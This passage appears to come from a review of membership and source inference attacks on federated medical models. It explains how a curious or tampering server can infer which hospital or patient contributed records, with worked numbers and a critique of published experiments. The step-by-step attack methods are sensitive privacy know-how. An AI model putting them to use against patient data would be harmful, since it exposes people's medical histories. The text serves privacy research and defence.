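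The server can test whether a record belongs to a particular participant. A participant sees only the average, so it tests whether any of the others had the record. In the photograph experiment, a participant's accuracy on this test fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. A hospital in a large consortium is therefore less of a threat than the server.

Seeing the updates helped much less with the hospital records than with the photographs. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a centrally trained model of the Texas data using only its predictions, they were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the observing server. The photograph model was also badly overfitted. When trained centrally, it was 99% accurate on its training data and 44% accurate on new images. The attack on the photograph model was much more accurate when the server observed later passes through the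 data. A server that observed five passes between the 100th and the 300th was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for one that observed five early passes, up to the 25th.

### Using the other hospitals as reference models

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker some known members in their federated experiments, and the likelihood-ratio test requires reference models. FedMIA, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, needs neither. If only one hospital can hold a record, the server can use the updates it already receives from the other hospitals to see what an update looks like without that record.

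Suppose the server wants to know whether hospital 3 trained on the woman's visit. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the shared model on her visit, and measures how closely each hospital's update points in the same direction. This measure, the cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions.
2. It fits a bell curve to the similarities of the nine other hospitals.
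3. It works out how much of that curve lies below hospital 3's similarity.

If the other hospitals average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and hospital 3 has 0.04, then hospital 3 is two standard deviations above the average, so its score for the round is about 0.98. The server averages the scores over all rounds and answers "member" if the result is above a threshold. A non-member may score highly in one round by chance but is unlikely to do so in most rounds. A second version of FedMIA uses the loss instead of the gradient.

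The method also discards any of the other hospitals whose similarity is more than three standard deviations above their average, in case one of them has the record too. With ten hospitals, this step never discards any of the other nine, because none of nine values can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations above their mean.

Zhu and colleagues tested FedMIA on DermNet, a collection of skin-disease images, usually with ten clients and 300 rounds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the gradient version found 62.27% of the target client's records when the model was AlexNet and 31.8% when it was ResNet18. A plain loss test found 0.27% with either model. The average is again misleading for ResNet18, where the attack's AUC was only 0.62 even though it confidently identified almost a third of the members.

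Uneven data made the attack stronger. With everyday photographs and AlexNet, the share of members found was 66.98% when clients had similar data and 98.4% when their data were uneven, at an alpha of 0.1. Some of this increase probably has little to do with memorisation. As Zhu and colleagues note, if a client's data contain only one class, an attacker can get good results from the label alone. Similarly, a patient's age of 71 is enough to rule out a children's hospital. A fairer test for hospitals with uneven data would use non-members with the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the members.

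Other attacks follow a record through many rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven, including FTA, which measures how quickly the model's confidence or loss on the record changes from round to round.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested FedMIA on their model, which turns a brain MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan for planning radiotherapy and so spares the patient a separate CT. Four centres with 79 patients between them trained the model for 20 rounds, and a fifth centre with 23 patients was used only for evaluation. The attacker was the server, which had access to each centre's updates. It achieved an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the centre.

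This is close to a worst case. The attacker had the original MRI and CT scans, and each centre had only 14 to 29 patients, about 70% of whom were in the training set. The centres also used different scanners, so if some of the non-members came from other centres, the attack may have partly detected scanner differences rather than membership. With four centres, the server can estimate its bell curve from only three other updates.

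When the researchers added secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates, the attack's AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres. They describe these values as near random, which seems right for three of them, but 0.23 is quite far from the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who knew to reverse the answers at that centre would get 0.77. With so few patients this may well be chance, but the test is worth repeating with more data.

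### Scores and embeddings from ECG models

An attacker's access can also fall between a finished model's predictions and the full updates. For example, some medical models are encoders, which turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues tested whether they could infer that a person's recordings were in an encoder's training data. They used four encoders and five public electrocardiogram datasets, training each encoder on one dataset at a time, without federated learning.

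The study compared three attackers. The first saw only a score for each ten-second stretch of a recording, such as how well the model could fill in missing parts. The second trained a small neural network on summaries of those scores. The third saw the embeddings themselves and checked how close a person's embeddings were to those of known members.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. In two of the smaller datasets, one from patients with congestive heart failure, the attacker with embeddings separated members from non-members perfectly for two contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same recording. In the largest dataset, from patients with high blood pressure, the same attack had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68 on those encoders. Hiding the embeddings did not always protect members. For one encoder that learns by filling in gaps, an attacker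 with only the scores reached an AUC of 0.944 in one small dataset, compared with 0.750 using the embeddings.

The perfect results are weaker evidence of a privacy risk than they seem, because all the non-members came from other datasets. The original recordings had different sampling rates, from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second, and converting them to a common rate can leave traces that a model detects. The attack may therefore have recognised the dataset rather than the person, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also set their threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, which is hard to measure in a small group. With 20 non-members, for instance, one false positive gives a rate of 5%.

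### How often a positive answer is right

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. A real attacker may be searching for a few members among many candidates, and then even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than correctly identified members.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 visits, of which 100 were in the training data (the members), and a test that flags 50% of members and 1% of non-members. The test will flag 50 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 34% of the 149 flagged visits were in the training data. If the attacker had equal numbers of members and non-members, 98% of the flagged visits would be members.

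Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, use the general formula:

share of positive answers that are right = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the proportion of candidates who are members, TPR is the share of members that the test finds, and FPR is the false-positive rate. If the FPR in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, about 83% of the positive results would be correct. A low FPR therefore matters much more than high average accuracy.

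Attackers also have trouble hitting the false-positive rate they aim for, because they can't see the real model's confidence on known non-members and have to set the threshold with their own reference models. In one test on everyday photographs, Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a rate of 0.001% and got an average of 0.033%. When 10% of the candidates were members, 91% of the attack's positive answers were right. That fell to 67% when 1% of the candidates were members, though this figure varied widely between target models.

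The model in that test had been trained with standard measures against overfitting, which reduced the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7% without making the model less accurate. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the share further, to 0.5%, and improved accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez measured success over all records and did not use medical data, which may explain why their results look more encouraging than those of Knolle and colleagues, whose most exposed skin model had also started from one trained on other images. Good training practice can lower the average risk and still leave a few patients exposed.

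They also found that retraining with different random choices considerably changed which records were flagged with the most confidence. A hospital therefore can't run one audit, remove the flagged patients and assume that the rest are safe. Averaging over many models, as Knolle and colleagues did, gives a more stable estimate of who is at risk.

The strength of the evidence for membership also depends on what the attacker already knows. The test in the example flags members at 50 times the rate of non-members, so a positive answer multiplies the odds of membership by 50. For a random candidate with a 1% chance of being a member, a positive answer raises that chance to 34%. For someone with a 10% chance, perhaps because the attacker knows that they made an emergency visit in the region, it rises to 85%. If the attacker is already 80% sure, it rises to 99.5%.

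## Inferring which hospital held a record

An attacker who is confident that a record was in the training data may then want to know which hospital held it. In the usual attack, the server runs each hospital's local model on the record and picks the hospital whose model has the lowest loss. This often gives the right answer, because a model tends to have lower loss on records it was trained on. But a hospital's model may also have low loss on a record because the hospital treats many similar patients, and most published results are consistent with either explanation.

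### Why the lowest loss points to the source

Hu and colleagues derived the attack in 2021 from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Let λ be the probability that the record z came from hospital k before anyone looks at a model. With ten equally likely hospitals, λ is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The server then receives hospital k's model. If that model is 30 times as likely to result from training with z as from training without it, the odds rise to 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%.

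To calculate such a ratio, Hu and colleagues make an assumption about training. They assume that the probability of ending up with a particular model θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on its training records) / γ)

Training is therefore more likely to produce models that fit their training records well. The temperature γ controls how random training is. When γ is close to zero, training almost always finds the best-fitting model.

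Adding z to hospital k's records multiplies the weight of each possible model by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/γ), where ℓ(θ, z) is that model's loss on z. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the next step is to divide by the average of this factor over all the models that hospital k might have trained without z. If we write that average as exp(−L/γ), then L is a kind of average loss on z among models that never saw it, with extra weight on the lower losses. The ratio becomes exp((L − ℓₖ)/γ), where ℓₖ is the loss of the model that hospital k actually sent. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio and converting the result to a probability gives

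P(z came from hospital k) = σ((L − ℓₖ)/γ + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns the logarithm of the odds into a probability. The full theorem also averages over what the server doesn't know about the other records and their sources.

Suppose z is the 71-year-old woman's visit. Models trained without it have a loss of 2.0 on it, which corresponds to a probability of about 14% for her true outcome. Hospital k's model has a loss of 0.3, or a probability of 74%. If γ is 0.5, the first term is (2.0 − 0.3)/0.5 = 3.4. The second is log(1/9), or about −2.2. The sum is 1.2, so the probability that hospital k held the record is σ(1.2), or about 77%. If hospital k's loss were also 2.0, the first term would be zero and the probability would stay at 10%.

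A lower loss always means a higher probability that the hospital held the record. If L and λ are the same for every hospital, the hospital with the lowest loss is the most likely source, and the server doesn't need to know L or γ to identify it.

Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for real hospitals. The largest hospital in the example has 30% of all the records and the smallest has 1%. If both have a loss of 0.3, the formula gives 93% for the largest and 23% for the smallest. If the largest hospital's loss were 0.9 instead, the formula would still give it 79%, but the lowest-loss rule would select the smallest. The experiments avoid this problem by taking equal numbers of target records from every client.

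L has a more serious problem. It describes the models that hospital k itself might have trained on its other records, but the server doesn't have those models. Hu and colleagues therefore interpret L as the average loss of the other hospitals' models, which is a fair substitute only when all the hospitals have similar patients.

### How the server gets each hospital's loss

The server needs the complete record, including the outcome, and the record's loss under each hospital's model. Hu and colleagues (2023) got these losses by running each model on the record. The server receives the models directly in FedAvg, can compute them from the gradients in FedSGD, and can imitate them in FedMD. An imitation's loss won't exactly match the original's, but the attack still succeeds if the estimate for the right hospital is the lowest. On a single graphics card, the attack took seconds for FedAvg and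 FedSGD and less than a minute for FedMD. Computation grows in proportion to the number of hospitals.

The server follows the agreed procedure throughout, so the hospitals cannot detect the attack. It can also save the updates and run the attack after training, for instance on a record it obtains years later.

### Results with ten clients

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on ten simulated clients over 20 rounds, with 100 target records from each client. The data were computer-generated records, shoppers' purchase histories, handwritten digits and small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows the attack success rate under FedAvg, averaged over five runs. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. "Nearly even" means an alpha of 100 and "very uneven" an alpha of 0.1. The number of passes is how many times each client goes through its own records in a round.

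| Data | Nearly even, 1 pass | Nearly even, 10 passes | Very uneven, 1 pass | Very uneven, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 19.2% | 18.9% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Purchases | 15.6% | 28.2% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| Digits | 12.1% | 13.5% | 58.4% | 42.3% |
| Photographs | 16.6% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 62.5% |

Uneven data made the attack more successful on every dataset, and the same pattern held for the other two training methods. Under FedSGD, the success rate rose from 12.7–19.1% with nearly even data to 50.2–63.9% with very uneven data. Under FedMD, with one pass over the private records, it rose from 15.1% to 42.5% on a second handwriting dataset and from 18.2% to 40.3% on a second set of photographs.

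The effect of extra passes was less consistent. When the data was split almost evenly among clients, going from one pass to ten tripled the success rate on photographs and nearly doubled it on purchases, but made little difference on the other two datasets. When the digits were split very unevenly, the same increase lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suspect that the extra training also improved each model on the other clients' digits, which would make the losses harder to tell apart.

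These rates come from the best of the 20 rounds, which a real attacker would have no obvious way to identify. Choosing the best round also makes weak results look better. Someone who guessed at random on 1,000 records, afresh in each of 20 rounds, would be right about 12% of the time in their best round. The 12.1% for nearly even digits is therefore hardly evidence that the attack works there.

The raw success rate is higher with fewer clients, mostly because guessing is easier. In the 2021 paper, the attack found the source of 55.2% of photographs with five clients and fairly even data. In the later paper, it found the source of 47.8% with ten clients, nearly even data and the same number of passes. The attack's advantage, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Hu and colleagues expect the attack to do worse with thousands of clients, but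 groups of hospitals are rarely that large.

### A server that alters the shared model

A server can identify the hospital more accurately if it interferes with training. *Where Does This Data Come From?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic idea as Nasr and colleagues' tampering attack on membership. Before sending out the shared model, the server raises the model's loss on the target record, and the hospital that holds the record is most likely to lower it again.

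The attack also uses altered copies of the record, such as rotated, cropped or noisy versions of an image. The server makes the shared model worse on the copies too, and then names the hospital whose model has the lowest average loss over the record and its copies. Chen and colleagues argue that the model of a hospital without the record may happen to have a low loss on it, but is less likely to have a low loss on all the copies.

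They tested the attack with the same numbers of clients, targets and rounds as Hu and colleagues used. The table compares the two attacks under FedAvg with ten passes.

| Data | Nearly even, server observes | Nearly even, server tampers | Very uneven, server observes | Very uneven, server tampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 18.9% | 24.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Purchases | 28.2% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
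| Digits | 13.5% | 17.3% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| Photographs | 51.1% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 74.3% |

The figures for the observing server are identical to those in Hu and colleagues' paper, so Chen and colleagues probably reused them instead of running the attack again. Part of each difference could then come from how the data happened to be split. But the gains of 12 to 21 points on very uneven data seem too large for the split to explain entirely.

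Most of the improvement seems to come from the altered copies. On very uneven purchase data, making the shared model worse on the record raised success from 66.2% to 69.8%, using altered copies alone raised it to 72.6%, and doing both raised it to 78.3%. On digits, making the model worse added 2.4 points and using copies added 17.8. An honest-but-curious server could also compare losses on altered copies, so it might achieve much of this improvement without tampering.

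Tampering makes the shared model less accurate. On very uneven computer-generated data, the full attack lowered accuracy from 91.65% to 88.51%. A gentler version kept accuracy at 90.87% and still found the source of 61.4% of the records, compared with 65.7% for the full attack. Hospitals might not notice a loss of less than one percentage point, especially if they have no untampered model to compare with. But a tampering server has to choose its targets before or during training, while a server that only observes can choose them later.

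The attack did worse under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises a local model for moving far from the shared one. With very uneven data, its success rate was 34.6% to 51.4%, depending on the dataset and the number of passes, compared with 63.7% to 78.3% under FedAvg. This makes sense because the attack depends on differences between the local models. Even the lowest rate was still more than three times that of guessing. FedProx does not guarantee protection against membership inference either. FedMIA worked well at every centre in Raggio and colleagues' brain-scan model, which used FedProx with only one local pass per round.

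### A memorised record or similar patients

Suppose the attack correctly names the heart centre as the source of the woman's visit. The centre's model may have a low loss on the visit because the visit was in its training data. The loss may also be low because the centre trained the model on hundreds of other elderly patients with heart failure, and the model would have predicted her outcome almost as well without her. In that case, the attack would have named the heart centre even if the hospital had left her visit out of the training data.

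The formula can distinguish these two cases if L is the loss that a hospital's model would have had on the record without training on it. Suppose the heart centre's model has a loss of 0.3 on her visit and would have had a loss of 0.5 without training on it. L is then 0.5 rather than 2.0, and the probability that the visit came from the heart centre is about 14% instead of 77%.

The heart centre may still be the most likely source because it sees more patients like her. That should affect λ, the probability that it is the source before anyone looks at a model. But Hu and colleagues' derivation assumes that a record's contents give no information about its source, although a patient's age alone can rule out a children's hospital. When hospitals differ, the lowest-loss rule combines evidence from the record's contents with any trace the record left in a model.

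The photograph results contain good evidence of both effects. When the data were nearly even, every client had roughly the same mix of classes, such as deer, dogs and trucks, so knowing that a picture showed a deer would hardly have helped to find its source. Yet success rose from 16.6% with one pass to 51.1% with ten, most likely because the local models memorised some of their training photographs.

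With very uneven data, the attack's success rate was already 56.8% after a single pass. There was no repetition within a round to increase memorisation, but the mix of classes differed greatly between clients. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to this difference. For example, a client with only deer photographs will have a model that does well on deer and badly on other clients' dogs and trucks.

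A rough calculation shows how accurate guesses based only on the class mix could be. When ten clients split the records of a class at an alpha of 0.1, the largest share is about two-thirds on average. Someone who knew the split and always named the client with the most photographs of the target's class would be right for about two-thirds of photographs drawn at random, without looking at any model. The experiments took 100 targets from each client instead, so the comparison isn't exact, but a success rate of 56.8%, or even 67.1%, clearly doesn't require memorisation. The server may not know the split beforehand, but it can infer much of it from the local models.

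The results on the digits probably reflect almost nothing except this effect. The attack barely worked on them when the data were nearly even, whatever the number of passes, but reached 58.4% success when the data were very uneven. FedMD looks similar, since success on nearly even data stayed at or below 20.5% even after ten passes over the private records. The server trains its imitation of a hospital's model only on that model's scores on public examples, which probably reveal which classes the model handles well but little about single records.

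Hu and colleagues conclude that overfitting is the main reason the attack works, and that uneven data cause much of the overfitting. However, they measure overfitting as the gap between a local model's accuracy on its own training records and its accuracy on a test set for the whole federation. A client that has only photographs of deer will show a large gap even if its model has memorised nothing, because most of the test set shows other things, such as dogs and trucks. It would be fairer to test that client's model on new photographs of deer.

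Their results for the shared models are better evidence that memorisation plays some part. With moderately uneven data and ten passes, the photograph model was right on 96.3% of its training records and 70.1% of test records, and the attack succeeded 55.8% of the time. The digit model was right on 99.7% of training records and 99.2% of test records, and the attack succeeded 22.1% of the time. The test records here are of the same kind as the combined training records, so the gap for photographs is real overfitting.

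Using altered copies of a record doesn't solve the problem. A heart centre's model that does well on a 71-year-old with heart failure will probably also do well if her blood pressure is a few points higher, whether or not it trained on her visit. The copies may reduce errors due to chance, but not errors that arise because a hospital has many similar patients. Chen and colleagues' attack gained 12 to 21 points with very uneven data and only 3 to 6 with nearly even data, which fits this explanation. But tampering could also work better on uneven data for other reasons, so the result isn't conclusive.

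If an attacker already knows that the woman's visit was in the training data, it hardly matters whether the loss is low at the heart centre because the hospital trained on her visit or because she resembles its patients. The visit must have come from one of the ten hospitals, and the heart centre is the right answer in either case. But if membership is uncertain, the low loss may mean only that she resembles the heart centre's patients, so it doesn't show that the hospital trained on her visit, or even that she was ever treated there.

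### Testing the attack on unused records

One way to separate the two explanations is to run the attack on records that a hospital holds but didn't use for training. Before training, each hospital would set aside a random part of its records, keeping all of a patient's visits together. The server would then run the attack on both the training records and the records set aside, and count how often it identifies the correct hospital in each group.

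If an attack named the right hospital for 57% of the training records and 55% of the unused ones, almost all of its success would come from recognising the kind of patient the hospital treats. If the figure for unused records were only 12%, most of its success would depend on the hospital having trained on the record. With 1,000 records in each group, a difference of about five points would rule out chance.

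This experiment is not difficult, but there seems to be no published example. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, every target was a training record. They set aside other records to measure accuracy before dividing the training records among the clients, so these test records never belonged to any client. Chen and colleagues followed the same set-up. Either group could have run a version of this experiment by dividing the test records among the clients in the same proportions as the training records.

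The NIST red-teaming event came closer, because some of its soybean records belonged to no client. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack assigned a record to the highest-scoring client only if that client's score was at least 1.5 times the average over the three clients under attack and also above a minimum set for that client. Otherwise, it answered "none". Allowing that answer is more realistic than naming a client for every record, but the paper reports only the overall accuracy, not how often the attack assigned an unused record to a client. The unused records were also a separate fifth part of the data, so they had no client of origin whose records they would resemble.

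Some of de Carvalho Bertoli's other results do suggest memorisation. On the model of the one client whose training records the attacker knew, two attacks each found all 13 training records while wrongly flagging at most 3% of 103 others. The conditions greatly helped the attacker. Each client had at most 95 of the possible training records available to the attacker, each record had 125,767 gene variants, and the clients made 100 passes over their data. In a separate simulation, a model trained over 50 rounds reached about 93% accuracy with 1, 5 or 20 passes per round. Hospitals may therefore be able to avoid much of this memorisation by making fewer passes, without getting a worse model.

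### The lack of tests on hospital records

Source inference research often uses hospitals as its motivating example, but there appear to be no published tests of it on the records of real, separate hospitals. Raj P V and colleagues' survey of attacks on federated learning lists three datasets for it: everyday photographs, handwritten digits and CHMNIST, the only medical one, which contains images of tissue from the large bowel. Hu and colleagues (2021) used CHMNIST and found that the attack was more successful when they increased local passes from two to six. But they divided the images among simulated clients using an alpha parameter, so the clients did not differ in the ways that hospitals do. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) extends the idea to finding every client that used a given person's data.

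In the closest clinical test, a study of brain scans, Raggio and colleagues tested whether a named centre had trained on a scan, not which of the four centres had. Their attack may also have partly detected differences between the centres' scanners. For example, one centre took its CT scans with an X-ray tube voltage of 140 kilovolts, and the others used 120. The centres had kept back about a fifth of their patients for testing, so a proper comparison was possible, but with only about 16 patients in total.

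It is hard to predict whether source inference would work better or worse on hospital records than on the benchmark data. Differences in hospitals' equipment and record-keeping could help identify a record's source. But few hospitals differ from one another as much as benchmark clients that hold only images of deer or only images of trucks, because most emergency departments see most kinds of patient.

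Class labels also reveal less about which hospital held a record when the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. In a test with equal numbers of records from ten hospitals, an attacker who knows only whether each patient developed heart failure can name at most two hospitals, one for each answer, and so can't be right more than 20% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to data with ten kinds of photograph or 100 classes of shopper. To exceed it on heart-failure records, an attacker would need to use the other fields or find traces of memorisation.

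The type of model may matter just as much. Hu and colleagues used small neural networks and left larger ones for future work. Knolle and colleagues' membership results suggest that large image models would memorise more, and that a simple method such as logistic regression on emergency records would memorise very little. With a simple model, source inference would probably depend mostly on differences between the hospitals' patients.

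Published success rates are also averages over all target records, so they could hide a few highly exposed patients, as averages do for membership inference. A success rate of 67.1% might mean that the attack is right about two-thirds of the time for every record, or that it is almost always right for some records and useless for others. A more informative test would report how often the attack is right when one hospital's loss is far below the others, since an attacker would be most likely to trust the answer then. It would also report each hospital separately, because the smallest may be much easier to identify than the largest.

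Finally, an attacker who successfully reconstructs a record doesn't need to have it beforehand or already know that it was in the training data. *Harvesting Private Medical Images in Federated Learning Systems with Crafted Models* (Shi, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes how a malicious server can recover patients' images from the updates that medical centres send. If the attacker running the server knows which centre sent an update, they also know where the recovered image came from, without comparing losses. But reconstruction doesn't always work. When Raggio and colleagues tried an older method that only observes the updates, they recovered the rough shape of a head but no identifiable detail, even after reducing each batch to a single image to make the attack easier.

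## Patients whose records lie at several hospitals

Source inference assigns each record to one hospital, but a patient may have records at several. The 71-year-old woman might have had a scan at a local clinic, an emergency visit at a general hospital and chemotherapy at a cancer centre. Each of those records has one source, but if the attacker wants to know which hospitals treated her, an attack that names only one will miss the other two.

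Patients with records at several hospitals are common. In *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap*, Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues (2022) matched the records of about 138 million patients in a US research network. Of these patients, 82.1% had records at only one organisation, 14.7% at two, 2.6% at three and 0.6% at four or more. Some of these organisations are insurers, so the overlap between hospitals alone is probably smaller. Most pairs of organisations shared almost no patients, but many of the pairs with a large overlap were unrelated health systems within 10 to 20 miles of each other. In *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, Schneider, Luintel and colleagues (2026) report that about a quarter of patients in England received care from more than one NHS trust in 2017/18.

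The hospitals may not know which patients they share. *Privacy-preserving data sharing infrastructures for medical research*, a 2021 review, notes that most systems for sharing medical data add the hospitals' records together without checking whether some belong to the same person.

### Testing for a person without the training records

*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent et al., 2022) uses the term distributional membership inference for attacks in which someone who knows only roughly what a person's data look like tests whether those data were used. In the paper's example, the attacker wants to know whether someone is in a database of cancer patients that contains daily measurements of weight and blood pressure. The attacker can estimate the person's weight by looking at them, and their blood pressure from their weight and fitness.

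Formally, each person's records are random draws from that person's own distribution, and the attacker guesses whether the training set included the target's records. A correct "yes" identifies the target only if nobody else has the same distribution.

Hartmann and colleagues show that a model can reveal that someone's data was used in training without memorising any single record, because the data may change the general relationship the model learns. But in their test, the target supplied 512 of 2,048 records. A patient with three visits among 100,000 would hardly change that relationship, so an attack on one patient probably works only if the model has learned something specific to them.

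Suri and colleagues independently proposed the same aim for federated learning in 2022, in early work on patient-level membership inference. Their two attacks need only the shared model's predictions:

- In the **loss-threshold attack**, the attacker runs the finished model on samples of the person's data and counts how many have a loss below a threshold. If the count is high enough, the answer is "yes".
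- In the **loss-across-rounds attack**, the attacker adds up the losses on the samples after every training round and counts the rounds in which the total fell. A high count again means "yes".

Suppose the attacker has records of five of the woman's visits from other years, and the model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Three of these losses are below a threshold of 0.3. If the attacker requires at least two, the answer is "yes".

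The attacker sets these thresholds using a few people whose membership it already knows. A hospital in the federation can use its own patients, since it knows which of them it included in its training data.

The main test used handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 people. Half of the writers were members, and their images were spread over 16 clients. The attacker had only images that the clients had not used for training, but knew whether 100 other writers were members. The loss-threshold attack was right for 82% of writers, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing the membership of only five writers was enough for a fairly successful attack, and having the exact training images helped only a little. The attack also worked after two rounds, before the model had overfitted, so it probably relied more on each writer's style than on memorised images.

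These results look weaker if members are rare. The attack found 89% of the members, so an overall accuracy of 82% implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-members. If one candidate in 100 were a member, fewer than 4% of the candidates it flagged would be members.

The shared model revealed more about which writers were in the data than models that each client trained alone did, and about as much as a model trained on the pooled images. This is probably because each client had only a few images per writer, while the shared model learned from every client's images. Federation could likewise increase the risk to a patient with one or two records at each of several hospitals.

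The attacks failed on a second dataset, lines spoken by 660 characters in Shakespeare's plays. The model predicted the next letter, and the characters use letters in much the same way, so its loss was almost identical for members and non-members. Even an attacker who had the exact training lines was right only 51% of the time.

Suri and colleagues also simulated 720 federations. In half of them, the attacks were no better than guessing. The attacks worked best with many fields per record, large models, at least 20 rounds of training and data in which the same values recur. The researchers compare such data to shopping baskets, and they compare data in which values rarely repeat to blood test results. This suggests that emergency visits with a few dozen fields, many of them laboratory values, may be less exposed, but none of the experiments used clinical records.

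The evidence from medicine is mixed. Knolle and colleagues' work on later visits suggests that data from outside the training set can weakly indicate membership. But the effect may mislead a loss test. In the earlier example of Alice, training on her normal electrocardiograms raises the loss on the record of her heart attack, so an attacker looking for low losses would take her for a non-member. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* gave a model part of a patient's health record and found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members.

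### Finding every hospital that used a person's data

Suri and colleagues' attacks can reveal that someone's data are in the federation, but not which clients hold them. Liu, Jiang and Zhu (2023), in *Subject-Level Membership Inference Attack via Data Augmentation and Model Discrepancy*, partly addressed this by testing whether particular clients used a person's data, even if other clients did too. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* tries to find every client that used the person's data.

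The attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which looks for patterns in the embeddings that the models compute on the way to a prediction. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Before the federation starts, the server trains 20 practice models. Half of them learn from some of the target person's data and some of another person's, and the other half learn only from other people's data.
2. It runs all 20 models on further data from the target person and collects the embeddings. It then trains a classifier to tell which embeddings come from models that had learned from that person.
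3. After the first round of the real training, it runs each hospital's local model on the same data. If the classifier recognises at least half of a hospital's embeddings, the server concludes that the hospital used the person's data.

The server attacks in the first round because averaging then spreads what one hospital's model has learned to all the others.

Unlike ordinary source inference, this attack doesn't require the exact training record or assume that only one client used the person's data. The server doesn't need to know how many clients did, but it must know how they train. In the experiments, it also held 75% of the target person's data, while the clients trained on the other 25%. The operator of a hospital federation usually wouldn't have that much of a patient's history, though an insurer might.

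The researchers tested the attack on 50 target people per dataset. Five of the ten clients used the target's data, so guessing would be right for 50% of clients. The researchers compared the attack with two others based on loss. One picks the clients with the lowest average loss on the person's data, and the other picks the clients that most often have the lowest loss. The researchers set both to name five clients.

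| Data | Embedding attack | Lowest average loss | Most often lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 88.8% | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Shakespeare characters | 63.8% | 45.2% | 34.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 50.4% | 42.4% | 37.2% |

The embedding attack worked well only on computer-generated people, whom the researchers had designed to differ from one another. It did no better than guessing on handwriting. The 2025 journal version of *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* adds a fourth dataset, but the best average accuracy is still 88%.

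The researchers describe the low scores in the last column as close to random, but an attacker who named the other five clients instead would have been right 66% of the time on Shakespeare and 63% on handwriting, which is better than the embedding attack on both. Longer training also helped the loss attacks. In a smaller test with 15 local passes instead of five, the average-loss attack reached 78% on Shakespeare, compared with 60% for the embedding attack. It is therefore not clear that embeddings reveal more than losses do.

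These results are hard to apply to hospitals mainly because one person supplied so much of each client's data. In the main test, the target person supplied half of the records at every client that had any of that person's data. When the researchers cut this share to 10%, the embedding attack fell to about 50% on both handwriting and Shakespeare, even though they had chosen ten people on whom it had worked relatively well. It stayed above 90% on the computer-generated data. Three visits by one patient would make up 0.3% of the records at the smallest of the ten hospitals and 0.01% at the largest.

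### An HIV clinic and a general hospital

Suppose one of the ten hospitals is an HIV clinic, and the hospitals now train on outpatient visits too. A 45-year-old man has a check-up at the clinic in March, then goes to the general hospital's emergency department with chest pain in June and again in July. The clinic trains on the check-up, and the general hospital trains on the June visit but sets the July visit aside for testing. Having records at both kinds of hospital is not unusual. *Trends and Comparisons of Utilization of Emergency Departments* found that between 20% and 23% of people with HIV in a Taiwanese cohort visited an emergency department in each year from 2006 to 2011.

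An attacker has the record of the June visit and asks all five questions about membership.

| Question | Correct answer | What it reveals about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level: is the June visit in the training data? | Yes | One of the ten hospitals treated him in June |
| Named-client: did the HIV clinic train on the June visit? | No | Nothing about whether he attends the clinic |
| Source: which hospital held the June visit? | The general hospital | Where he went with chest pain |
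| Participation: did the HIV clinic take part? | Yes | Nothing about him in particular |
| Patient-level: are any of his data in the training data? | Yes | He has been a patient at one or more of the ten hospitals |

None of these answers reveals that he attends the HIV clinic. If 1,000 of the hospitals' 50,000 patients go there, the attacker can infer from the patient-level "yes" only a 2% chance that he is one of them.

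If the attacker instead has the March record, perhaps as a list of blood pressure and cholesterol values with no diagnosis, source inference would reveal the HIV clinic. An attack that correctly found every hospital with the patient's data would also reveal it, whichever of his records the attacker started with.

A wrong answer from source inference can reveal as much as a right one. The clinic's model was trained on the man's check-up record, so it might also have the lowest loss on the record of his June visit if the two are similar. Source inference would then attribute the June record to the clinic. This would count as an error in an experiment, because the record came from the general hospital, but the attacker would still have identified a clinic where he is a patient.

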